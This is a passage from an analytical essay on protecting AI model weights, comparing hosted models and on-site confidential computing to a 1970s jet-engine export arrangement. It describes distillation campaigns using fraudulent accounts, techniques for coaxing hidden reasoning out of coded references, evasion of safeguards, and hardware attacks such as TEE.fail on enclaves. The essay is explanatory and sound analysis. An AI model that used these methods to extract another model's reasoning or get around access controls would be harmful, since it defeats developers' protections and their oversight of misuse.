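Secrecy explains only part of that gap. Any new manufacturer has to prove to regulators that its engine is safe and then persuade airlines that it will last. This takes years even when the design is sound. China also had less reason to hurry while it could buy LEAPs. The 2025 suspension gave it more reason, so its earlier pace may be a poor guide to how quickly it closes the rest of the gap.

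## Selling answers while keeping the weights

An airline cannot buy thrust without receiving the whole engine, including its core. Customers of a hosted model receive only answers, so they have no weights to examine. Hosting is the most common way to sell AI while keeping the weights. But a rival can learn far more from a model's answers than from an engine's thrust.

### From question to answer

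Suppose a software company wants a hosted model to find a bug in its program. It opens an account and receives a key, a long password that identifies its requests. Its software sends the key, a question and the relevant code over the internet. So far the company has only the key and its own question and code.

The developer's servers check the customer's key, divide the submitted text into tokens and send them to the chips that hold the weights. The chips produce the answer one token at a time. The customer cannot log in to these machines. The answer is ordinary text, which the customer can keep or copy indefinitely, whatever the terms of service say.

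Many models also write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and developers often withhold it. Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, explains its method in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). Claude summarises its reasoning, and the customer gets a coded reference instead of the full version. The customer's software can send the reference back with the next question so the model can continue from its earlier reasoning. The reference is the closest thing in the arrangement to a sealed core, because the customer can hold and use it but is not supposed to read what it stands for.

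Customers sometimes use a model through a company other than its developer. According to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, someone who uses Claude through Amazon's cloud service sends requests to Amazon. Amazon promises not to share inputs or outputs with the model's developer, so Anthropic may see little of what such customers do, though they still have no access to the weights.

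Selling answers while keeping the weights is stricter than the CFM56 arrangement, in which the core went to France and the locked room no longer protected it once airlines owned the engines. Customers of a hosted model never own the weights. The developer can also change the model overnight or close a customer's account, leaving the customer with only the answers it already has. An engine maker can only stop supplying parts. When China reported that its two CFM56s had burned, General Electric could not test the claim by switching them off.

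Selling a model's answers lets the customer learn more from use than the sealed engine core did. Snecma's test-stand measurements gave it only a target to aim for, but a model's answers are text that developers can use to train other models.

### How distillation works

Distillation has four basic steps:

1. The copier assembles a large set of questions or tasks in the areas where it wants its own model to improve.
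2. It sends them to the stronger model, usually called the teacher, and saves the answers.
3. It discards answers that are wrong or badly written.
4. It trains its own model, the student, on the remaining pairs of questions and answers, adjusting the student's weights until its answers resemble the teacher's.

The copier never learns the teacher's weights. The two models may have different architectures and entirely different weights and still answer many questions alike. The copier also doesn't need to break in, because the developer's own servers send out every answer, though the copier may have lied about its identity to buy them. Developers commonly use the same technique to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models, and CNAS notes that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, offers customers tools for it.

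A strong model can also help copiers without supplying answers to imitate. CNAS describes copiers using one to clean their training data and grade their own model's work. Grading matters because developers now do much of their training by giving a model hard problems and rewarding it for solving them. A simple program can check a sum, but judging whether a large program has been converted correctly into another language takes a very capable grader. A student model trained this way finds its own solutions, so the teacher's ability may limit it less than if it only imitated the teacher's answers.

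In the Defense Science Board's 1976 ranking, access to a hosted model would be closer to a teaching contract than to the sale of a finished product, because the customer can ask follow-up questions at any time.

Distillation works best on skills that are fully visible in the output, such as step-by-step reasoning, programming and the use of software tools. A copier learns little from it about how the developer trained the teacher, runs it cheaply or would build the next model. The copier might work some of this out with the student's help, since a model that can write good code can help with AI research. Safeguards are also unlikely to carry over, because a copier has little reason to collect examples of refusals, which could in principle teach a student to refuse dangerous requests.

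Anthropic says that in its own research, distillation from a leading model helped a student model move towards dangerous biological and cyber capabilities even when the collected exchanges contained little about either subject. If so, a developer cannot protect its most sensitive capabilities just by refusing questions about them.

### The campaigns of 2025 and 2026

In early 2025, after DeepSeek's cheap R1 model had surprised the industry, OpenAI accused the Chinese company of distilling its models, according to Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026). OpenAI repeated the charge in a letter to a congressional committee on 12 February 2026. In the letter, as quoted in Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, OpenAI said that Chinese firms had moved on from collecting reasoning to "more sophisticated,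 multi-stage pipelines", and that they got around its restrictions through third-party routing services.

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published that same month, it accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, each consisting of one request and the model's response. Its September report described campaigns by seven laboratories.

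| Laboratory | Period | Exchanges | What Anthropic says the laboratory did |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Reported February 2026 | Over 150,000 | Collected reasoning and used Claude as a grader |
| Moonshot AI | Reported February 2026 | Over 3.4 million | Targeted coding, data analysis and tool use |
| MiniMax | Reported February 2026 | Over 13 million | Targeted coding and tool use |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | Over 400,000 | Replayed its own users' sessions through Claude |
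| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million | Collected reasoning to train its Qwen models |
| Moonshot AI | May to July 2026 | Over 23 million | Passed customers' requests to Claude and kept some of the results |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July 2026 | Over 3.4 million | Cleaned collected reasoning and graded outputs |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12.1 million | Passed some customers' requests to Claude and extracted its reasoning |

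According to the same September report, SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude, and MiniMax set up a shell company to resell American models and collect its customers' exchanges with them.

These figures can't be added into a total because they cover different periods. The News International's *Alibaba's 28.8m exchanges reveal China's AI extraction strategy* (2026) also reports an earlier count for Alibaba, 28.8 million exchanges from more than 25,000 accounts between April and June, which overlaps with the later one. Not every exchange is training data, either. Moonshot answered customers by forwarding their questions to Claude and displaying the replies as the work of its own model, Kimi, though Anthropic found that Moonshot had saved at least some of these exchanges.

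Anthropic says it identified the February laboratories with high confidence from internet addresses, the data attached to requests and, in some cases, information from other companies. It traced some accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers. Outsiders cannot check most of this, and Anthropic benefits if customers and legislators see its Chinese competitors as imitators. The US government supports the general charge. A White House memo of 23 April 2026, reported in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), accused actors based mostly in China of using proxy accounts to copy American models. In September the NSA, CISA and FBI named six companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) and said the Chinese government was probably aware of the activity.

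The companies have said little. None of the three accused in February had responded publicly when the trade publication TechInformed reported the story, and CNA's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that Alibaba did not immediately answer a request for comment in September. The Chinese embassy in Washington did respond to the April accusation, calling it "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. By September, China was promising countermeasures if the United States used the allegations to hold back Chinese AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

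Some people also find the complaint hypocritical, since publishers and authors accuse American developers of training on their work without permission. American companies learn from Chinese models too. Tom's Hardware relays a report that the American firm Thinking Machines used other companies' models, including one from Moonshot, to generate early training data for its Inkling model. But Moonshot publishes that model's weights for anyone to use, so this is weak evidence of a double standard about fake accounts.

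### How much did the copiers gain?

Nobody outside the companies has been able to properly measure how much distillation has helped them. CNAS says a clean test would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data. Analysts have neither the model nor the data, and the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The research institute Epoch AI found meaningful improvements on particular benchmarks in limited measurements of publicly available distilled models. These results show that distillation works, but not how much of any Chinese company's progress came from it.

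The volume of text offers a rough check. CNAS cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI that the 16 million exchanges reported in February came to between 150 billion and 400 billion tokens. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used only 6.4 billion tokens when it trained R1 to imitate good solutions. CNAS says that even a third of the February total would exceed this by orders of magnitude, but a third is 50 to 133 billion tokens, or about 8 to 21 times as much. DeepSeek's actual share was also far below a third. At the average length that Lambert's estimate implies, its exchanges come to:

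150,000 × 9,375 = 1.4 billion tokens (low estimate)

150,000 × 25,000 = 3.75 billion tokens (high estimate)

Both are smaller than the R1 dataset, so the February figures alone cannot explain R1. DeepSeek may have taken much more from OpenAI, or from Claude without being noticed, and its traffic in July 2026 was far heavier.

Chinese models' benchmark results are also inconclusive evidence of distillation. The models come closer to American ones on programming benchmarks than on abstract puzzles. Distillation would produce this pattern, but CNAS points out that a company with limited computing power would also produce it by concentrating on skills that customers pay for.

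CNAS gives more weight to the companies' behaviour, arguing that in a fiercely competitive market it would be a "remarkable strategic error" to invest so much in distillation if it were not worthwhile. This is a reasonable argument that the companies expected to gain something, but it is weaker evidence of how much, because some of the traffic had other uses. Anthropic says Alibaba also used Claude to help build its training infrastructure and to study model architectures. In experiments, Anthropic found "significant uplift" from fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected, but its report does not give the size of the improvement.

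### Defences and what they cost honest customers

A simple defence is to limit how much each account can use. The reported numbers show why this achieves little. The February campaigns averaged fewer than 700 exchanges per account in total:

16,000,000 ÷ 24,000 ≈ 667 exchanges

At Alibaba's peak in 2026 it was sending nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts:

3,000,000 ÷ 3,500 ≈ 857 exchanges per account per day

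A programmer with an automated coding assistant could plausibly send several hundred requests in a day. A limit low enough to stop the copiers would also stop some of the developer's best customers, and the copiers could open more accounts. Anthropic found one reseller running over 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, with the distillation traffic mixed with ordinary requests.

Identity checks make new accounts harder to create. Anthropic can require customers to prove who they are when it sees signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, and it bans those who fail. It has also tightened verification for students, security researchers and start-ups, whose programmes the copiers had exploited most. Honest users in these groups now face more paperwork, and they may be the least able to produce company documents. The checks do not catch someone using a key stolen from a legitimate business,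 or a laboratory that buys records of other people's conversations and so needs no account.

Hiding the reasoning makes each answer less useful for training, but it also makes it harder for customers to see where an answer went wrong. One laboratory trying to get around this tested different techniques in more than 12,000 requests, most of which failed, then used the successful ones on a larger scale. Moonshot and DeepSeek got the model to turn its coded references, the one sealed object that customers hold, back into the full reasoning. Anthropic has since stopped new accounts from changing the earlier parts of a conversation that led to the reasoning. Some legitimate programs also make such changes, for instance to shorten a long conversation and save money.

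Developers also look for suspicious patterns across accounts. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) summarises the signs the American agencies list, including use around the clock without human variation, new subscriptions that quickly reach their limits, and coordinated behaviour across groups of accounts. A business that runs automated jobs overnight also shows the first two signs. Detection also requires developers to monitor their customers, and the privacy promises cloud companies make to their own customers make that harder.

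The agencies' more aggressive advice carries the greatest risk for honest customers. They suggest that developers give suspected copiers less detailed reasoning or inconsistent styles, or send their requests to a weaker model without notice. In confirmed cases, developers can secretly alter the answers. The changes are kept secret because a copier who knew about them would switch accounts. But a customer wrongly suspected would pay for a good model, receive a worse one and have no reason to complain. Anthropic said in February that it wanted countermeasures that would not degrade the service for legitimate customers. Secret downgrades seem unlikely to meet that standard unless detection is almost perfect.

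Some evidence suggests that defences change what copiers do. According to Anthropic, Zhipu tried to extract cyber skills from Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available model, but gave up because the safeguards were spoiling the results. Its employees then turned to an older Claude model and a rival American company's best model, because they judged those to be less well protected. One developer's precautions may therefore mostly push copiers towards other developers, unless all of them take similar precautions.

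### Controlled information in the answers

Answers can also contain sensitive information unrelated to how the model works. A perfectly protected model might still explain to a foreign customer how to cool a military turbine blade. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that American export rules on technical information apply whether an engineer or a model produced it. The State Department, which licensed the CFM56 venture, controls information about weapons and other defence articles, and the Commerce Department controls technology with both civil and military uses.

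The same researchers tested for this problem for the Law Reform Institute. Working with an expert in the State Department's rules, they asked models from four leading American developers straightforward questions about several categories of military equipment. Every model produced information that would probably count as controlled in at least one category. The researchers did not build anything to check whether the answers were correct, and they treat the test as proof that the problem exists rather than a measure of its size. They also did not try to get around the models' safeguards, so a determined user could probably have obtained more.

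Export rules exempt published information, and models learn largely from public text. But a model can combine scattered facts into instructions that nobody has published, and an answer sent to one customer is not a publication. The exporter is most likely the company that runs the model. It could be liable even if the customer tricked the model into answering, because civil penalties do not depend on intent.

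In 1973 General Electric had to ask before sending information about the core, so officials could decide what it was allowed to send. An AI developer cannot list a model's answers in advance. Classifying a single piece of technical information can take an expert hours, and the result depends on the recipient's nationality and location, which users can lie about. Just Security concludes that developers cannot check every answer reliably, cannot block whole technical fields without ruining the product, and cannot ignore the rules without risking a violation. The article recommends that the agencies concentrate on the most dangerous technologies and consider whether foreign models already provide the same information.

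The need for such rules seems to be growing. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had found users in China, Russia and Yemen developing software for weapons or gathering intelligence for weapons programmes. Jacob Klein, who runs its threat intelligence team, told CNA that a year earlier the models would not have been as good at improving a drone or a missile's software. This shows that people were using a commercial model for the kind of work the export rules exist to control, though it does not establish that any answer broke those rules.

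### A weak barrier or a late copy?

CNAS argues that distillation lets competitors get around the protections developers have paid to put on their weights. It also saves Chinese companies some of their scarce computing power, because American chips generate the training data. Once one company has trained a model on Claude's answers, others can distil from that model without dealing with Anthropic, particularly if the first company publishes its weights.

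The usual reply is that distillation produces an inferior copy that arrives later. The copier must wait for a release, collect the answers and then train on them. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours, but it still had to do the training. The copier also needs a good model of its own to start from. Anthropic adds that large-scale distillation takes advanced chips. This is plausible, but it also helps the case for restricting chip sales to China, which Anthropic has long supported. The White House memo, as quoted by the security association ASIS International, claims only that the copies appear to perform comparably "on select benchmarks". Moonshot passed customers' requests to Claude, which also suggests that Kimi was not yet a full substitute, unless the aim was purely to collect data.

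The reply is convincing about the most advanced models but less so about the market for less advanced ones. Many customers will accept a somewhat worse model that is much cheaper, as an air force may accept an engine that wears out early. The delay is also shorter than it is for jet engines. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, written after DeepSeek's success, cited estimates that Chinese AI was seven to ten months behind American AI overall, whereas China's CJ-1000A engine will be at least a decade behind the LEAP.

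Sealing the weights still gives the developer considerable control over copying. Someone who stole them could generate as many answers as their computers allowed, read all the model's reasoning and remove its safeguards, and the developer could not cut off their access. The Cipher Brief warns that Chinese companies could distil stolen models into smaller, cheaper ones. Someone copying the model through a hosted service has to pay for or steal each batch of answers, and the developer has some chance of noticing.

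Penalties would probably not make much difference. Another article in Just Security argues that companies' technical defences have not been enough and proposes trade restrictions and sanctions on the laboratories responsible. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubts that the US government's plans would frighten the laboratories. They already work through resellers and false identities, so the government would have to act against the intermediaries too.

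The surest protection so far has been to limit sales of the model. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the general public cannot use. This may be partly because few people could try. A developer that keeps its best model from most customers also loses sales that would help pay for the next one.

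## Running protected weights on hardware that someone else holds

Some customers can't send their questions to a developer's computers, because a law or a duty of confidentiality requires them to keep the data in their own building. Since 2025 a few developers have offered to run the model on machines inside the customer's building instead, where encryption and special chips are supposed to stop the customer from reading the weights. This arrangement is the closest AI equivalent of the core that General Electric sent to a locked room in France.

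### Who wants the model on site

Google announced in April 2025 that its Gemini models would run on customers' premises. *Bringing Gemini and Google Agentspace to you on-premises* (Shirodkar, 2025) describes two forms of the underlying system, one connected to outside networks and one "air-gapped", meaning it has no such connection. The US government had already authorised the air-gapped system for Secret and Top Secret work. A year later, *NVIDIA and Google Cloud Collaborate to Advance Agentic and Physical AI* (Buck) still described Gemini as being in preview on customers' premises, so progress seems to have been slow.

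Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells a similar arrangement called AI Factories. As AWS (2025) described it at launch, the customer supplies the space and electricity, and AWS installs and runs the machines. Infobae's *AWS permitirá ejecutar Claude dentro de los centros de datos* (2026) reports that AWS and Anthropic added Claude on 2 December 2026, and that Claude had previously run only on servers operated by Anthropic or a cloud company. Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models are also becoming available this way.

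The first interested customers were the Turkish bank Akbank, the Brazilian legal software company Forlex and Brazil's state-controlled oil company, Petrobras. According to Clubic's *Pour la première fois, Claude d'Anthropic peut tourner dans le data center* (2026), Akbank is interested because Turkish rules restrict where banks may keep systems and data, and Forlex because Brazilian law firms have to protect their clients' secrets, while Petrobras is still weighing the cost and feasibility. *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Akbank is already using Claude on site, but Clubic says the bank is only looking closely at the offer. Clubic is more likely to be right, since AWS says installation normally takes three to six months once the building is ready.

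Data centres abroad and cloud companies that resell models raise the same problem on a larger scale. Whenever a developer rents computers, its weights sit on someone else's hardware. Brookings notes that companies put the machines that answer queries near users because distance slows the answers, and many will therefore be in other countries.

Developers could refuse to allow their weights on customers' hardware, but they would lose business. Infobae, citing TechCrunch, reports that a growing number of companies are adopting models with published weights, which they can run on their own equipment without depending on any AI lab. A bank that cannot run Claude on its premises can already run one of these models there instead.

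### From encrypted file to answer

A computer normally needs the decrypted weights to run a model. Methods for computing on encrypted numbers exist, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) described them as too immature for large models. Designers therefore have to choose where to decrypt the weights.

The usual answer is confidential computing, in which a processor sets aside a protected area, called an enclave, and shields it from everything else on the machine, including the owner's own operating system. Pattern Labs, a security company since renamed Irregular, worked out with Anthropic how to run a model this way. Combined with what the chip maker NVIDIA says about its products, the process looks roughly like this:

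1. The developer encrypts the weights and sends the file to the customer's site. It can sit on ordinary disks there, because it is useless without the key.
2. The machine starts a small program, the loader, inside an enclave. The hardware encrypts the enclave's memory and switches off the debugging tools that an administrator could otherwise use to watch it.
3. The hardware computes a short fingerprint of the software it has started and signs it. This signed report is the attestation. The private signing key in an NVIDIA chip is fused in at the factory, and no software can read it.
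4. A key server, which the developer may run, checks that the signature is genuine and that the fingerprint matches software the developer has approved.
5. If everything matches, the server sends the key for the weights, locked so that only that enclave can open it. If anything differs, it sends nothing.
6. The loader decrypts the weights inside the protected area and loads them into the AI chips.
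7. The customer's questions enter in encrypted form and the answers leave in encrypted form. The weights stay inside.

The AI chips are the difficult part to protect because they are separate from the main processor, and the weights have to travel between the two. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes chips that decrypt data themselves and encrypt the links among up to eight of them. NVIDIA says they run at up to 98 percent of normal speed, so performance is no longer a strong reason to leave the protection off.

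Other chips need a workaround in which the main processor's enclave takes exclusive control of an unprotected AI chip. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this is not fully secure, because data passes between the two unencrypted. The newsletter writer elsiejang1 notes in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* that Google's own AI chips do not support confidential computing and that Anthropic uses chips from Google, Amazon and NVIDIA. An attacker can target whichever chip or site holding the weights is least secure.

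According to NVIDIA, the check in step 4 typically happens once, when the machine starts. A check at startup can show that the right software was running on a genuine chip at that moment, but it can't detect tampering that begins a week later, which matters when the machine is on someone else's premises.

### Whom each side has to trust

NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes three parties that distrust one another. The model's owner fears that the operator of the machines will copy the weights, the customer fears that someone will read its data, and the operator fears that the others' software will attack its systems. Confidential computing reduces the number of people each party has to trust, but it doesn't remove the need for trust.

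| Relied on | By the customer, for | By the developer, for |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Enclaves that work, and signing keys that nobody has extracted | The same |
| Writers of the loader program | Not keeping or sending out questions and answers | Not letting the weights out |
| Whoever controls the key server | Little, unless the same server also guards the customer's data | Releasing the key only to approved machines |
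| Operator of the machines | Keeping the service running | Keeping the hardware physically intact |
| Customer | – | Keeping intruders, and its own staff, from tampering |

The loader is the easiest of these to check. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend letting every party read its source code and having each party build it separately to confirm that the version in use matches that code. The loader doesn't need to contain any secrets, so the developer loses nothing by publishing it. General Electric could not have reassured Snecma or the US government this way, because any description of the core detailed enough to check would have revealed part of the secret.

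Control of the key server matters more to the developer. The simplest arrangement is to use the cloud company's key service, but then the cloud company, or anyone who takes over the developer's administrator account, could change the access rules and decrypt the weights. A server on the developer's premises avoids both problems, though the developer has to build it well and the customer's site must be able to reach it. An air-gapped installation cannot contact that server, so the system that releases the key has to be inside the customer's building, and the developer can no longer withhold the key the next time the machine starts.

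In an AI Factory, AWS fills several rows of the table. It runs the machines, provides the key service and designs Nitro, the hardware that isolates them. AWS says the latest version, Nitro v7, gives its staff "zero operator access". A third party, NCC Group, reviewed such claims for Nitro in 2023, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, but that was well before v7. Infobae, citing TechCrunch, says Nitro v7 was one reason Anthropic agreed to let Claude run outside its usual environment, and Amazon says it meets security requirements that Anthropic set. These statements are reasonable evidence that Anthropic is satisfied, but weaker evidence that the seal would hold, because both companies are selling the product.

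Most marketing of confidential computing is about protecting the customer's data. Kerner's *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (2026) reports that the Canadian developer Cohere now uses it in its Model Vault service so that Cohere itself cannot see what customers submit. The Weight Custody Manifest (WCM), a standard that the security company OPAQUE released in September 2026, instead protects the developer's weights. It lets a developer specify the conditions under which a machine may decrypt them, and withdraw access later. "WCM protects the model from the customer," an OPAQUE executive said in Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026). OPAQUE says it has run the exchange of evidence for a decryption key on an NVIDIA chip and on AMD and Intel servers. But the public demonstration uses made-up evidence and a placeholder key, so passing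 its 91 tests shows only that the program's logic is right.

Protecting the customer's data can also make the model easier to copy. If neither AWS nor Anthropic can see the questions, neither can spot a customer who is collecting answers for distillation. The customer is still a known company with a contract and a fixed number of machines, which limits how much it can collect. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) suggested that the loader might one day refuse to run a request unless an automatic safety check had signed it. This would put the monitoring inside the seal. But if the check could not report to anyone, it could only block individual requests, and most copiers' requests look ordinary.

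### How long a copy takes

Suppose a model has 1.05 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights, and stores each in one byte. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say the largest models have from hundreds of billions to a few trillion, so this one is large but not extreme. The file is:

1,050,000,000,000 × 1 byte = 1.05 terabytes

A byte is eight bits, and a 10-gigabit link, which is ordinary equipment in a data centre, carries ten billion bits a second:

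1,050,000,000,000 × 8 ÷ 10,000,000,000 = 840 seconds = 14 minutes

After those 14 minutes the thief has a working model, provided the file was not encrypted or the thief also has the key. Another copy takes another 14 minutes. The developer's copy is unchanged, so nobody finds anything missing. When someone steals a CFM56 engine, somebody notices that it has gone, and the thief has to steal again to get a second one. Running the stolen model takes a set of expensive chips, but any suitable chips will work, without an enclave or a key server.

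Because the file is so big, a developer can make this kind of theft much slower without hurting customers. Anthropic has considered adding limits on how fast data can leave the servers that hold readable weights. Answers are small by comparison. If an installation produced 10,000 tokens a second, at about four bytes each, it would send out 40,000 bytes a second. At that speed the weights would take:

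1,050,000,000,000 ÷ 40,000 = 26,250,000 seconds ≈ 304 days

Stealing the model would take nearly a year, during which the thief might be caught or the model might go out of date. The limit works well in the developer's own data centre but much less well on a customer's premises, where the encrypted file is probably already on disks the customer can reach. A dishonest customer needs only the key, which is typically 32 bytes long and would take less than a thousandth of a second to send under the same limit. The customer can also keep the encrypted file for years and wait for someone to find a weakness in the chips or the encryption.

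A broken seal is much worse for weights than it would have been for the engine core. If Snecma's engineers had opened the core in 1975, they would have seen the shapes of the parts but would still have had to learn how to make them. An AI customer who gets past the enclave can use the model without learning anything more. The enclave therefore has to provide all the protection that General Electric got from both its locked room and the difficulty of casting turbine blades.

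### What physical possession does to the seal

In October 2025, researchers from Purdue University and the Georgia Institute of Technology published an attack called TEE.fail on the enclaves in recent Intel and AMD server processors. SecurityWeek reports that someone with physical access to a server could use it to extract secret keys, including keys that sign attestations. Two similar attacks published shortly before had worked only on machines with an older type of memory. According to The Hacker News (2025), TEE.fail succeeded in some cases even on fully updated machines that still counted as trustworthy.

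An attacker with a stolen attestation key can make an unprotected machine look like a protected one, and the key server relies on the key's signature to decide whether to release the weights. The researchers showed that this also defeats NVIDIA's protection for AI chips, which depends on the main processor's enclave. A year later, Help Net Security noted the same limit in its report on OPAQUE's standard, saying that checking a signature does not detect whether an attacker has already taken the signing key out of the hardware.

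Intel and AMD did not dispute that the attack worked. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists three recent generations of the company's server processors among those affected. But both companies consider physical attacks of this type outside what their products are meant to stop, according to *New TEE.Fail Side-Channel Attack Extracts Secrets from Intel and AMD*, a summary by the security firm OffSeq. SC Media reports that neither company planned to issue a fix. OffSeq knew of no use of the attack outside the laboratory.

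The chip makers' position makes sense for a cloud company's data centre, which has its own guards and worries mainly about hackers and other customers. It makes much less sense when the seal is supposed to stop the person who has physical access. In the blog post *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, the security expert Schneier (2025) objects that physical access is "exactly the threat model" enclaves are supposed to handle. He is right about how people use the word "enclave", but a developer who read the chip makers' documentation carefully would have known that the chips lacked this protection.

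TEE.fail also required control of the server's operating system. A customer that runs its own machines has that control, but AWS runs the software in an AI Factory, so a dishonest bank employee would need to break into AWS's systems as well as open the case. The published attacks were on Intel's and AMD's enclaves, so they do not show whether Nitro v7 would resist someone with the same access. Nitro v7 may be stronger, or researchers may not have had one to take apart.

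Anthropic had anticipated some of this. In June 2025, four months before TEE.fail, it wrote that the features needed to share encrypted memory with AI chips were not yet well established, and that for the time being it would rely on its compute providers to keep the data centres physically secure. It called the work early and declined to predict what products might result. Eighteen months later, Claude was available inside buildings that belong to customers, probably partly because the hardware had improved and partly because Anthropic had decided that contracts and AWS's supervision made up for the hardware's remaining weaknesses.

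### RAND's security levels

How strong the seal needs to be depends on who might try to break it. In 2024 RAND set out five security levels for model weights, each defined by the attackers it should usually stop:

| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers taking easy opportunities |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and the developer's own insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking organisations |
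| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those organisations |

AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) describes the SL5 attacker as an organisation with more than a thousand staff that can spend years recruiting the target's employees, tampering with hardware before delivery and trying to break in over the network, all at the same time. Most businesses will never need to withstand such an attacker. RAND recommended the top two security levels for models whose theft would be dangerous.

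RAND wanted developers to use confidential computing at those two levels when it was available, but with conditions that Pattern Labs and Anthropic summarise. The enclave must resist physical attack, the key that encrypts the weights must be created inside the enclave and stay there, and all the code that runs inside must be audited and signed. TEE.fail suggests that servers relying on the affected Intel and AMD processors fail the first condition unless someone guards them. A developer following RAND's advice could therefore send an ordinary model to a bank with today's chips, but would struggle to justify sending one with dangerous cyber or biological skills. Anthropic's list for AI Factories is consistent with this. It includes Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, with Fable in only some regions, and leaves out Mythos.

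Outside assessments suggest that developers are well short of the top security levels even on their own premises. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought that most leading developers might already be taking the measures required at the lower levels. But a 2025 report, covered in TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, concluded that neither the data centres nor the laboratories could keep a capable state from stealing weights. In a talk called *Security*, Lisa Thiergart, who works on standards for SL5, said that researchers at AI companies sometimes still kept weights on their own laptops. Sealing a machine in a bank does little to protect the weights if there is an unencrypted copy on a laptop elsewhere.

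*Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the Washington research institute IAPS, found that new AI data centres were not on track to resist advanced state attackers. IAPS considered sites outside the West especially vulnerable, and noted that adding protection later is harder than building it in. It also expected companies to spend too little on security, because they would not suffer all the harm from a theft that damaged national security. In 1973, by contrast, General Electric had its own commercial interest in keeping Snecma out of the engine core, which was also what the US government wanted.

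The standards for the top level are unfinished. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart and colleagues, 2026), published in May as version 0.1, covers ten families of controls and marks gaps that might need the government's help. In July the US standards agency NIST published a first draft of *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), which analyses threats to AI data centres.

### Guards, inspections and alarms

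If the chips can't be secured against someone with tools, physical access to them has to be restricted. General Electric did this in France by sending its own employees to work on the core and keeping Snecma's out of the room. A developer could in principle require a customer to keep the chips in a locked room inside the data centre that only AWS's staff could enter. When AWS launched AI Factories, an analyst quoted in TechTarget's *AWS AI Factories target hybrid cloud AI infrastructure* questioned whether AWS had enough people to install and maintain hardware on customers' sites. His concern was service quality, but the same shortage would affect security. AI servers need repairs far more often than a new engine core does, and each repair gives someone an opportunity to open the case.

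The room would also have to stay locked for longer. Snecma's restrictions seem to have lasted less than a decade and covered a few development engines, but every machine holding a model needs protection for as long as the weights are worth stealing. Guards employed by the customer would offer some protection against burglars but very little against the customer. Akbank would presumably want to enter its own building in a fire, and the Turkish authorities could insist on entering regardless of what AWS's contract said.

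Alarms inside the machine depend less on who employs the guard. Banks already use small sealed devices that store encryption keys and erase them when someone opens or drills into the case. A server could do the same with the key that decrypts the weights. The developer could make the alarms fairly sensitive, because the machine could get the key again after an engineer inspected it. But a rack of servers is much harder to wrap in sensors than a device the size of a book, because it is larger and needs cooling, cables and regular replacement of parts.

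Inspection can be partly automatic. The developer can require each machine to repeat a security check every few hours and stop sending keys to any machine that doesn't respond. But withdrawing a key only affects machines whose protections still work. If the customer copied the weights before the machine stopped responding, the developer learns at best that something may have happened.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes buildings designed from the start for SL5. They would divide the system into strictly separated parts, use devices that physically let data flow in only one direction, and have mathematically checked designs for the most critical components. RAND thinks organisations could build them now with proven technology. They would be inconvenient, with few connections to the outside, software that rarely changes and tight limits on who can enter, so RAND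 recommends them for national security, emergency response and trials rather than for general business.

Even then, the model's answers have to leave the building. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, told AI Frontiers that there was no reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and be sure that nobody could extract its weights. Researchers had already recovered part of an OpenAI model just by sending it queries. Decades of attempts have shown that people can use encryption keys a hundred million times without revealing them, Nevo said, but nobody has comparable experience with models.

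## Government control of weights and of access: the 2025 rule and the 2026 Fable 5 order

Developers decide which customers and which buildings to trust with a model unless a government decides for them, as the US government has tried to do twice. In January 2025 it issued a rule that would have required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced unpublished models abroad. Foreign customers could still have used those models over the internet, which is like using an engine's thrust without having access to its core. In June 2026 the government ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using two particular models, even though the weights were staying where they were.

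### A licence for weights

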